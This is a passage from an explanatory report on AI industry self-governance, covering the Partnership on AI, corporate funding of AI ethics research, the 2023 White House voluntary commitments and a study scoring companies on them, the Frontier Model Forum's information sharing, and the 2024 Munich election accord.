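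In March 2023 the Institute responded to racing among AI developers with an open letter asking them to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Blue and Hogan note that the letter quoted the Asilomar principle on planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" and complained that this planning was not happening. Musk signed the letter, then announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* records that two months after the letter, all three signed a one-sentence statement warning that AI posed a risk of extinction but asking for no particular action.

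| Principle | What would break it | What signatories or their companies did | Did they break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research culture (4) | Keeping important methods from other researchers | OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method in 2023, citing competition and safety | In spirit, yes, but the principle sets no minimum of openness |
| Race avoidance (5) | Dropping a safety check in order to release before a rival | Google and OpenAI helped to found the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, while competing to release stronger models | Only evidence about a particular dropped check could settle it |
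| Shared benefit (14) | Nothing that anyone could point to | Developers offered both free and paid products | Too vague to break |
| AI arms race (18) | Competing to build weapons that choose and kill targets on their own | Google withdrew its promise not to design AI for weapons in 2025 | The change of policy alone does not break it |
| Recursive self-improvement (22) | Letting AI rapidly improve AI without strict controls | Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training, and has a safety framework that covers AI research | It depends on what counts as "strict" |

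## Industry bodies and sponsored research conferences, 2016 to 2022

### The Partnership on AI

The industry group that Aguirre hoped would bring more openness was then about four months old. On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that would study AI's effects on society and recommend good practice. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) names Suleyman of DeepMind and Horvitz of Microsoft as its first co-chairs. Both had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), Suleyman called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". The founders also said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, suspected that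 the founders partly wanted to calm public fears about AI.

Partnership on AI first planned a board of ten, half of them from the companies. After Apple joined, the board had six directors from companies and six from civil society, universities and philanthropy. Its *Transparency and Governance* explains that the bylaws require equal numbers from the two groups. The directors approve the overall strategy and admit new members, but they do not decide a project's conclusions. The six companies paid the early costs through multi-year grants, and a company cannot reserve its main donation for a particular project.

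These rules make it hard for one company to dictate a report, but they are less effective against a preference that all the companies share. If the company directors vote together on an evenly split board, the others cannot outvote them. The reverse is also true, but a company can also withdraw its donations, and most nonprofits have none to withdraw.

By October 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit or civic groups. It had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, overseen a contest to detect deepfakes, and asked governments to create special visas for AI researchers. The visas would also have benefited the companies that hire those researchers. The Partnership published an explainer on facial recognition but took no position on it. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology, while other members, including the American Civil Liberties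 Union (ACLU) and Amnesty International, were campaigning to ban it.

Access Now, an organisation that defends human rights online, resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020, about a year after joining and four days after the Partnership's annual meeting ended. In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support them.

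Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat in *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* that changing an industry takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons pointed to "incremental choices" that companies had already made, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in the deepfake contest, and mentioned work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved.

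Access Now's complaint about bans is weaker, because a body that needs agreement between sellers of a technology and people who want to outlaw it will rarely take a side. Its complaint about company behaviour is more serious, and Lyons did not really answer it. A large company gives up little by entering a contest, and outsiders can't check a change without knowing who made it. The clearest change on facial recognition in 2020 came during the mass protests in June, when Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling it to police.

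The Partnership is still active. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) gives its revenue as 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic. Its recent work includes a review of how developers document their models and a framework for labelling and handling AI-generated media, for which supporting organisations submit case studies of their own practice. It also contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its partners include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the ACLU. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were members in 2020 but are no longer listed. Groups leave for many reasons, so their absence does not prove that they shared Access Now's view. Anthropic is not listed either, and much of the joint work on frontier safety now takes place in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all companies.

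In July 2026, at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Partnership announced two tools for assessing whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said in a press release carried by KBEW 98 Country that the field does not lack principles and that "what it lacks is proof". Access Now had made a similar complaint six years earlier. It also attended the 2026 meeting and addressed the governments directly, according to its *Oral Statement* (2026).

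### Eighty-four sets of principles

The Partnership's founding tenets are one of many sets of ethical principles for AI that institutions have published. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) tried to collect them all and found 84. No database existed, so they searched in stages. They found 27 documents through four web pages that listed them, and another 28 in the first 200 results of each of six Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". References in those documents led to 17 more. They kept watching for new ones until 23 April 2019 and added the last 12.

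The documents include the Asilomar AI Principles, OpenAI's charter and Google's AI principles. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18, and 88% of the total had appeared after 2016. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34, while none came from an African or South American country. This imbalance is partly due to the search, which covered only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek and so excluded any principles published only in Chinese or Spanish.

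One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then grouped the tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half. The wording often hid disagreement:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What different documents meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Publishing source code, explaining how data is used, or stating a system's limitations |
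| Justice and fairness | 68 | Removing bias from data, or giving people a right to challenge decisions |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Preventing discrimination, loss of privacy, or physical injury |
| Responsibility | 60 | Holding developers, institutions or the industry responsible, or even the AI itself |
| Privacy | 47 | Building in technical protections, or passing new laws |
| Doing good | 41 | Benefiting customers, all of humanity, or "all sentient creatures" |
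| Trust | 28 | Encouraging people to trust AI, or warning them not to trust it too much |

Some of these differences followed the writers' interests. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main supporters of audits as a way to make AI transparent, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. Companies also mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness and bias. Engineers can measure and reduce bias, while discrimination is grounds for a lawsuit. In the earlier model of promises, an audit raises *p*, the chance that somebody notices a breach. A technical fix that the company designs and checks itself may improve the product but barely changes *p*.

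The principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them makes it harder to give people control over their own data. A company can endorse both fairness and privacy without saying which takes priority.

### Ethics washing, or preparation for law?

Jobin and colleagues mention the suspicion that companies use such documents to escape regulation. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) develop this suspicion by comparing technology companies with tobacco companies. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to cancer, tobacco companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers promising to cooperate with people who protect public health. They then funded a great deal of research, most of it on subjects other than the health effects of smoking, and later cited this funding in court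 as proof of their social responsibility. Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar pattern in the late 2010s, when technology companies lost public trust and began to publish principles and fund ethics research. They include the Partnership in this pattern and quote a complaint that no nonprofit "has any power in this partnership".

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge an important gap in their comparison of AI companies to tobacco companies. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. No such collection exists for AI companies, so the two researchers do not claim that the influence is deliberate. They think money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to.

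The main reply to the ethics-washing charge is that a shared vocabulary prepared the way for law, and Access Now's own history supports this reply. When it joined the Partnership, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards must follow. One of its staff, Fanny Hidvegi, was then on an expert group appointed by the European Commission, whose ethics guidelines are among the 84 documents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers to those guidelines in its preamble and turns transparency into specific duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It also bans some uses of AI and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, the subject on which the Partnership had stayed silent.

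In Europe, then, the reply is at least partly right, but it works best for guidelines that a government commissioned because it was considering a law. It is a much weaker defense of a company's own principles, which no legislature requested and which the company can rewrite when it likes. Google, for example, dropped its promises on both weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Access Now's *AI Action Summit* noted. The two accounts are also compatible, since principles might have given lawmakers useful terms and given companies a few years without rules. The Act came five years after the European guidelines, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without them.

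### Who pays for AI research, and who writes it

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, where other researchers review the papers. A company can therefore sponsor a conference while its employees write papers for it, review other papers and help organise the event. The 2025 organising committee of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia.

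Abdalla and Abdalla studied how widely technology companies funded university researchers. They listed the 267 tenure-track computer science researchers at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and read their websites and CVs. They recorded whether each person had ever received a grant or award from any of fourteen technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also recorded a broader category of ties, which added funding from these companies for graduate study and any past job at them, including internships. They repeated the count for people working on AI and for the 49 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020.

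Their headline percentages leave out the many people whose CVs had too little information. The last column below shows the lowest possible figure for the whole group, if none of these people had ties, and the highest, if all of them did.

| Group and type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
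| AI researchers, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI researchers, any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| AI ethics, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

At least 65% of these ethics researchers had received money from the companies at some point, a high share even as a minimum. The true figures are probably below the headline ones, because researchers with awards to list are more likely to publish a full CV. Among known cases, 58% of AI ethics researchers had received direct funding, the same share as AI researchers in general, so the table gives little support to the idea that companies single out ethicists for funding. The four universities are also richer and closer to industry than most.

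Abdalla and Abdalla also found that, of 17 opinion articles on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* since 2015, ten had an author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies. At NeurIPS between 2015 and 2019, every workshop on ethics or fairness except one had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for one of them. The exception was a workshop on finance whose organisers included four heads of AI from large banks.

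### The dispute at FAccT

Corporate influence is more awkward at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), because its subject is the harm that algorithms do. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) presented their critique, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, at the conference itself. They examined one paper in detail, a 2021 audit of software from Pymetrics. The software scores job applicants by how closely their test results resemble those of an employer's successful staff.

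Pymetrics paid the university team that audited its software and agreed with the team on what to examine. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The team found that the software met a guideline in American employment law, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If half of the male applicants pass, at least 40% of the female applicants should pass. FAccT hides authors' names from reviewers, and in 2021 it did not require full disclosure of funding during review. The lead author was on FAccT's executive committee.

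Young and colleagues object that the audit accepted the company's narrow definition of fairness. This objection is sound, because software can pass the four-fifths test and still reject disabled applicants unfairly or measure nothing relevant to the job. They also object that nobody would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, which is a reasonable guess. Finally, they complain that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance to advertise its product as "independently audited". But the company web page they cite is dated May 2020, ten months before the conference, so Pymetrics may have been advertising the audit regardless of FAccT's decision.

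The auditors disclosed the arrangement in the published paper. They also had a practical defence, because Pymetrics let them see its source code, which outsiders normally cannot see. Researchers who refuse every company's terms may stay independent but learn very little about how the companies' systems work. Later auditors of AI developers face the same choice.

Young and colleagues describe companies as FAccT's primary sponsors, which is only roughly true by number. Their lists show six companies among eleven sponsors in 2021 and five among eleven in 2019, with foundations making up most of the rest. Corporate presence was clearer among the organisers. At least nine members of the steering committee worked for technology companies, while nobody on the executive committee came from a civil rights or activist group. Company money could also help critics. In 2020 Google's AI ethics team rented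 a flower shop near the conference for a fair where activists presented their work. Young and colleagues call this the best example of activist participation so far, but add that it made Google look radical.

Others at FAccT had similar worries. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reports a survey of 60 authors, reviewers and organisers, one of whom wrote that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Some respondents still wanted industry researchers to contribute because many of them were good.

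FAccT began asking for more detailed funding disclosures in 2022. Its programme still includes critics of the industry. A 2025 session mapped corporate power in military AI spending, and in June 2026 the conference included a paper co-written by boyd on how the people who fund and build AI maintain their wealth and power, according to boyd (2026), *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*. These examples make it hard to accept Young and colleagues' claim that corporate capture had closed the conference to critical voices, though critics can speak at an event without having much say in how it is run.

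### More recent measurements

*Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) is the best recent count of sponsorship, and it covers far more than ethics. It recorded 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies at 168 of 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The share of conferences with company sponsors rose from under half to over 70% between 2005 and 2009. Sponsorship of machine learning and computer vision grew sharply after 2015, and one vision conference in 2017 had more than 100 corporate sponsors. Theoretical computer science saw no such growth. Fewer than 20% of the companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships. Sponsorship across all fields declined moderately after 2020, which Wang tentatively links to the pandemic. Because the count gives small and large donations equal weight, it doesn't measure how much any conference depends on its sponsors.

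Company authorship has also fallen from its peak. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracked five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of papers with a company author had declined notably since 2018–2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers at top AI conferences with direct industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then dipped to 9% in 2022.

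Companies can contribute a smaller share of papers without losing influence. University research may have grown faster, or companies may be withholding more of their work, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If secrecy is the reason, company views take up less of the programme, but outside researchers also learn less about the most capable models, which safety norms most need to cover.

### What a funding tie can show

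A researcher's tie to a company is a reason to favour it, but does not prove that the researcher did so. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) states that proving this would require showing that, without the company, researchers would have asked different questions or discussed their results differently. The paper suggests comparing periods or fields with a lot of industry involvement to those with little.

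In medicine, researchers can compare hundreds of clinical trials that test whether a drug works, some funded by companies and some not. Reviews of these trials find that sponsored ones favour the sponsor more often. Young and colleagues report that many sponsored trials use good methods, and that the bias comes from how companies interpret results and which results they publish. AI ethics has no comparable set of papers that address the same question under different funding, so the medical findings are a good reason to suspect a similar bias there, but they do not show that it exists.

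Counting ties to industry can understate or overstate their extent. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) points out that counts of authors' grants and employers miss the pressure on a researcher whose department depends on company money. Counts of papers can make ties look more widespread than they are. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in half of the papers it examined but in only 21% of the authors. Chance alone could produce such a gap. If 21% of authors have ties and every paper has three authors picked at random, the probability that a paper has at least one author with ties is 1 − 0.79³, or about 51%. In fact the ties were very concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of the industry investment.

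A strong correlation between funding and friendly conclusions could mean either that money changes what researchers think or that companies choose researchers who already agree with them. The second involves no dishonesty, but it can still shift a field, because the researchers a company likes can hire more students and write more papers. Some people with ties are also fierce critics. Mohamed Abdalla, who co-wrote *The Grey Hoodie Project*, had been an intern at Google, so he would count as having a tie under the paper's criteria.

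The most direct evidence of influence on content in this period came from inside Google. In 2020 Reuters obtained documents in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some of their research. The same year Google tried to stop its staff from putting their names on a paper about the dangers of large language models. FAccT published the paper in 2021, when the conference's sponsors included DeepMind, a subsidiary of Google's parent company.

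## The 2023 White House pledges and whether companies kept them

In the 2010s, companies wrote most of their principles for the general public. In July 2023, several of these companies made promises to the White House that were specific enough for researchers to check later whether they had been kept.

### How the pledges came about

In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration then hosted a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders separately in July.

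On 21 July seven companies announced their commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection AI, a start-up that Suleyman ran after leaving Google. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) lists the executives who went to the White House that day. At least three of them had attended the Future of Life Institute's conferences: Suleyman, Kent Walker of Google, and Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic.

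Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, the chip maker Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI (best known for labelling data) and Stability AI. By then the administration had consulted twenty foreign governments about the commitments. Apple signed alone in July 2024, after announcing its own AI features (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

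Officials chose promises partly because they had few other options. They admitted to Axios they could not tell whether a given AI product was safe, which Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, called "a bad place to be in". In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people later said voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation.

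From the first day, there was no clear way to hold companies to the pledges. Axios found no standard for judging whether a company had met them, and the White House could not say when companies would report or when anyone would check. The 2023 pledges never had deadlines, unlike the White House accord of September 2026, which later acquired them. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, promised in an interview carried by Michigan Public to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but added that the country needed legislation. Axios also raised the concern that the pledges would give Congress an excuse to delay tougher bills.

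The pledges led to a binding rule for a while. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that built on and partly replaced them, requiring developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the pledges, which the companies had said they intended to keep until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

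### Eight promises, and the models they covered

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the July pledges.

| Commitment | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To try to make its models fail or cause harm, using its own staff and outside experts, and to cover weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias |
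| 2. Information sharing | To "work toward" sharing information about risks with companies and governments, and to join or found a forum on safety standards |
| 3. Security | To protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and insiders |
| 4. Outside reports | To reward outsiders who report weaknesses |
| 5. Labelling | To develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated audio and images |
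| 6. Public reporting | To publish the abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests of each major new model |
| 7. Research | To prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy |
| 8. Public benefit | To build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and to support education about AI |

Companies would have wanted to do some of these things anyway, because guarding their most valuable trade secret and advertising what their models can do serve their own interests. Letting outsiders red-team their models and publishing unflattering results are more burdensome, and there the pledges went beyond what companies already wanted to do.

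Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out two gaps. The fifth commitment does not cover text, although Axios had reported that it did, so the companies promised nothing about written disinformation. The second, more serious gap is that companies promised to look for dangers before releasing a model, but not to hold the model back if they found any. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were meant to fill that gap. The pledges also left out copyright, jobs and training data, three of the subjects on which the companies faced the most criticism.

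In July the companies limited the commitments about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others as examples of that frontier. A company behind its rivals could therefore keep releasing improved models without testing them, as long as none took the lead. Most of the September signatories were far behind the leaders, so they would have promised very little under these terms. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, instead applied these commitments to models more powerful than the best one the signatory itself had produced.

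To see the difference, suppose a single number could measure how powerful a model is, and the best model anyone has released scores 90.

| Case | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company goes from 90 to 95 | Covered | Covered |
| A company whose best model scores 60 releases one that scores 75 | Not covered | Covered |
| The same company releases a cheaper model that scores 50 | Not covered | Not covered |
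| The leading company has built a 95, keeps it private, and releases a 92 | Covered | Not covered |

The change in the last row created a loophole. In July the comparison was with models already released, but in September it was with the best model the company had "produced", which could include one that nobody outside the company had seen. There is no sign that any company relied on this reading, and officials probably did not intend it. The September text was also softer in other places. Companies had to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only as far as their contracts allowed, although companies write many of those contracts themselves.

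### Scoring sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of whether companies kept the pledges. The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledges' wording, and judged 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

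The four researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies, then used an AI search tool to find more. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator, and all four discussed the disagreements.

The two scorers had agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. The paper calls this substantial, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random, each saying yes 53% of the time, would agree on about half. The scorers were therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement, mostly because the pledges were vague. Nobody can say with much confidence, for example, whether a company has taken enough steps to "advance privacy".

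| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 37% or 47% |
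| Scale AI | September 2023 | 37% or 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The paper gives two different scores each for Palantir and Scale AI. Apple had five months between signing and the cut-off, while the others had at least fifteen.

All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to new models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every danger on the list. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, but Wang and colleagues interpreted this very loose pledge harshly. They gave OpenAI no credit for the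 $2 million AI education fund it had set up with Microsoft, because the fund concentrated on what AI can do and left out its nature, limitations and effects.

### From a promise to a score

For example, Wang and colleagues took three indicators from the text of the commitment on model weights. This commitment is one of the more important ones because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

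| Words in the pledge | What earned a point | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | Security measures that protect the weights in particular | Yes: secure research environments | Yes: measures such as requiring two people to approve access |
| "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | No evidence found | Yes: its safety policy mentions one |
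| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | A statement that only authorised staff can reach the weights | Yes: an internal system that controls access | No: its policy discusses access tools but does not mention weights specifically |
| **Score** | | **2 of 3, or 67%** | **2 of 3, or 67%** |

Anthropic and OpenAI got the same score for different reasons, and neither missing point is good evidence of a broken promise. Anthropic lost its point over the wording of a policy. OpenAI may well have had a programme to detect insider threats but chosen not to describe it publicly, so that potential insiders wouldn't learn how it worked.

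Microsoft also earned two points, and Amazon and Google earned one each. The total was 8 out of a possible 48 points, or 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The paper also gives an average of 23%. The two figures differ because the first counts Palantir as a zero, while the detailed tables automatically give it all three points because it does not develop frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time).

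Some of the zeros are less alarming because the companies publish their model weights. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.3, the model on which the researchers judged Meta, and of Stability AI's flagship model. Published weights no longer need protection from theft, although a company still needs to guard them until release. This doesn't explain the zeros for Apple and Adobe.

### How far to trust the scores

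A zero meant that Wang and colleagues had found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored the same as one that broke it. They acknowledge this, and also that companies had not promised to publish the information except under the sixth commitment. (The first commitment also included a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures.) The researchers thought it fair to judge companies on their disclosures anyway because they had made their promises so publicly. The scores are a fair measure of openness, but the overall average does not show what share of the promises companies kept.

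The sixth commitment is a better test because a company that discloses nothing has failed to meet it. Companies averaged 64% on its seven indicators. Only five of the sixteen, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published tests of severe dangers such as help with weapons. The scoring was still a little stricter than the promise, because companies had agreed to report the safety evaluations they "conducted", and one that never tested for severe dangers had nothing to report.

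The score for the fourth commitment was too low for another reason. Companies promised to set up bounties or prizes for people who report weaknesses, *or* to include AI in their existing bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta received half marks even though they had done what they promised. If either option were enough, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

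Other scoring choices favoured the companies. Eight received full marks for labelling audio and images although none of them had a flagship that produced either. Without the points awarded because an indicator did not apply to a company, the overall average falls to about 50%. Companies also kept points when they were doing something that worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

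These errors partly cancel out, and none of them would bring Apple's score close to OpenAI's. A deeper problem is that the study has no measure of what companies would have done without the pledges. Its search covered everything from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first company signed, and some of the evidence is older. The study gave Salesforce a point for protecting children based on the company's role in a task force, citing a document from 2019. It also credited Microsoft with co-founding a group that sets standards for labelling media, which began its work in 2021. Both efforts are useful, but a promise made in 2023 cannot have caused either.

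A better test would score signatories and comparable non-signatories before and after July 2023. If the signatories rose from 40% to 53% and the others from 30% to 40%, then 10 points of the signatories' 13-point gain probably came from industry-wide changes, leaving 3 attributable to the pledges. Such a study would be hard to do because almost every leading American developer of the time signed. Companies could supply some of the evidence by reporting what they changed after signing.

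Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask companies for precise commitments, each with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that the company had reached it. They also recommend fitting commitments to the company, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that does not build models to guard their weights. A later set of White House pledges, on sexual images made without consent, gave different companies different duties. Finally, they recommend that the public be able to verify the results, for example through a report from each company six months after it signs.

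The last recommendation would be the easiest to adopt. Eight companies had already published or discussed their progress, but mostly by standards they chose themselves. Meta counted its public reports about its models as information sharing. Salesforce counted a bounty programme that did not clearly cover its AI. Wang and colleagues recommend the example of Anthropic's web page, which lists every commitment the company has made next to what it has done about it. Precise commitments would be harder to get, because an administration that wants seven rival companies to sign on the same day has a reason to leave out the difficult details.

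### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies' second commitment was to found or join a forum on safety standards. Five days after the July announcement, all the original signatories except Amazon, Meta and Inflection launched the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, but Inflection never did.

Besides holding workshops, the Forum publishes technical reports, including some on how to write a safety framework. It also helps fund outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. The Forum lists the first grants in April 2024 and more recipients in December 2025. In June 2026, the Forum testified at a House subcommittee hearing on AI security.

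Its most distinctive work is the exchange of information between competitors. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
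- worrying capabilities, such as an ability to help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so each company is safer if all of them share what they find. But a company that discovers one has a good reason to keep quiet, because the discovery is embarrassing and a warning helps its rivals. The agreement gives companies a confidential way to share jailbreaks, and lawyers check that they comply with competition law.

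The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It does not give the number of exchanges or an example of a danger that one prevented. Only members could take part, although the Forum planned a trial with other frontier companies. Its founding mandate had also included governments and other interested groups. The confidentiality is reasonable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but it means that outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own account of how well the system works.

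The agreement came twenty months after the pledge to share information, and three months after the cut-off date in Wang and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues had nevertheless given all six members the point for sharing non-public information with other companies, because they belonged to the Forum. That looks generous, since by the Forum's own account its members spent the year before the agreement working out what they could share and getting legal protections. During that year the Forum had tried out briefings, mainly about work that members were publishing anyway, and had helped members notify researchers at other firms.

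### Did membership make a difference?

The six Forum members took the top six places in the study, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership automatically earned points on two of the 30 indicators, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the members average 73% and the others 42%, so the indicators account for only about 3 points of the 34-point gap.

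The Forum could have caused some of the rest. Members can learn from its technical reports how others carry out safety tests. Meeting every few weeks can also make each company's practices common knowledge, and a company may be embarrassed to be the only one without a bounty programme.

Selection is a more likely explanation for most of the gap. The Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models and can show a commitment to safety, and the White House wrote its pledges for such companies. Most members are also very large and have departments to write the documents that earned points. Amazon and Meta had belonged for only seven months at the cut-off, yet they scored well above every non-member, though below the four founders. Such a short membership is unlikely to explain their whole lead over non-members.

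Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average (69%) than those that signed in September (45%). This largely repeats the finding about Forum members, because the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection. Only Inflection can help separate the two explanations, early signing and Forum membership. It signed in July, stayed out of the Forum and scored 37%, much like the companies that signed in September. Its score is weak evidence that membership matters more than signing early, because Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which would be enough to explain why Inflection published few safety documents that year.

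### The Munich accord on elections

Technology companies made a second, narrower set of promises on 16 February 2024, when they announced an accord on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political leaders and security officials. More than forty countries, with over four billion people, were due to hold elections that year, and AI had made it easy to fake a politician's voice or face. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported twenty signatories on the first day, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The total later reached 27.

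The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) was for technology companies to sign, and civil society groups were not parties to it. The companies made eight commitments: to develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive material on their platforms, respond to it, work with one another, be open with the public about their policies, consult civil society and experts, and help educate voters.

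A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, checked what the companies had done. Its assessment, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), is based on three opportunities signatories had to report their progress.

| Date | Opportunity to report | Who reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A letter from Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee | 85% of companies |
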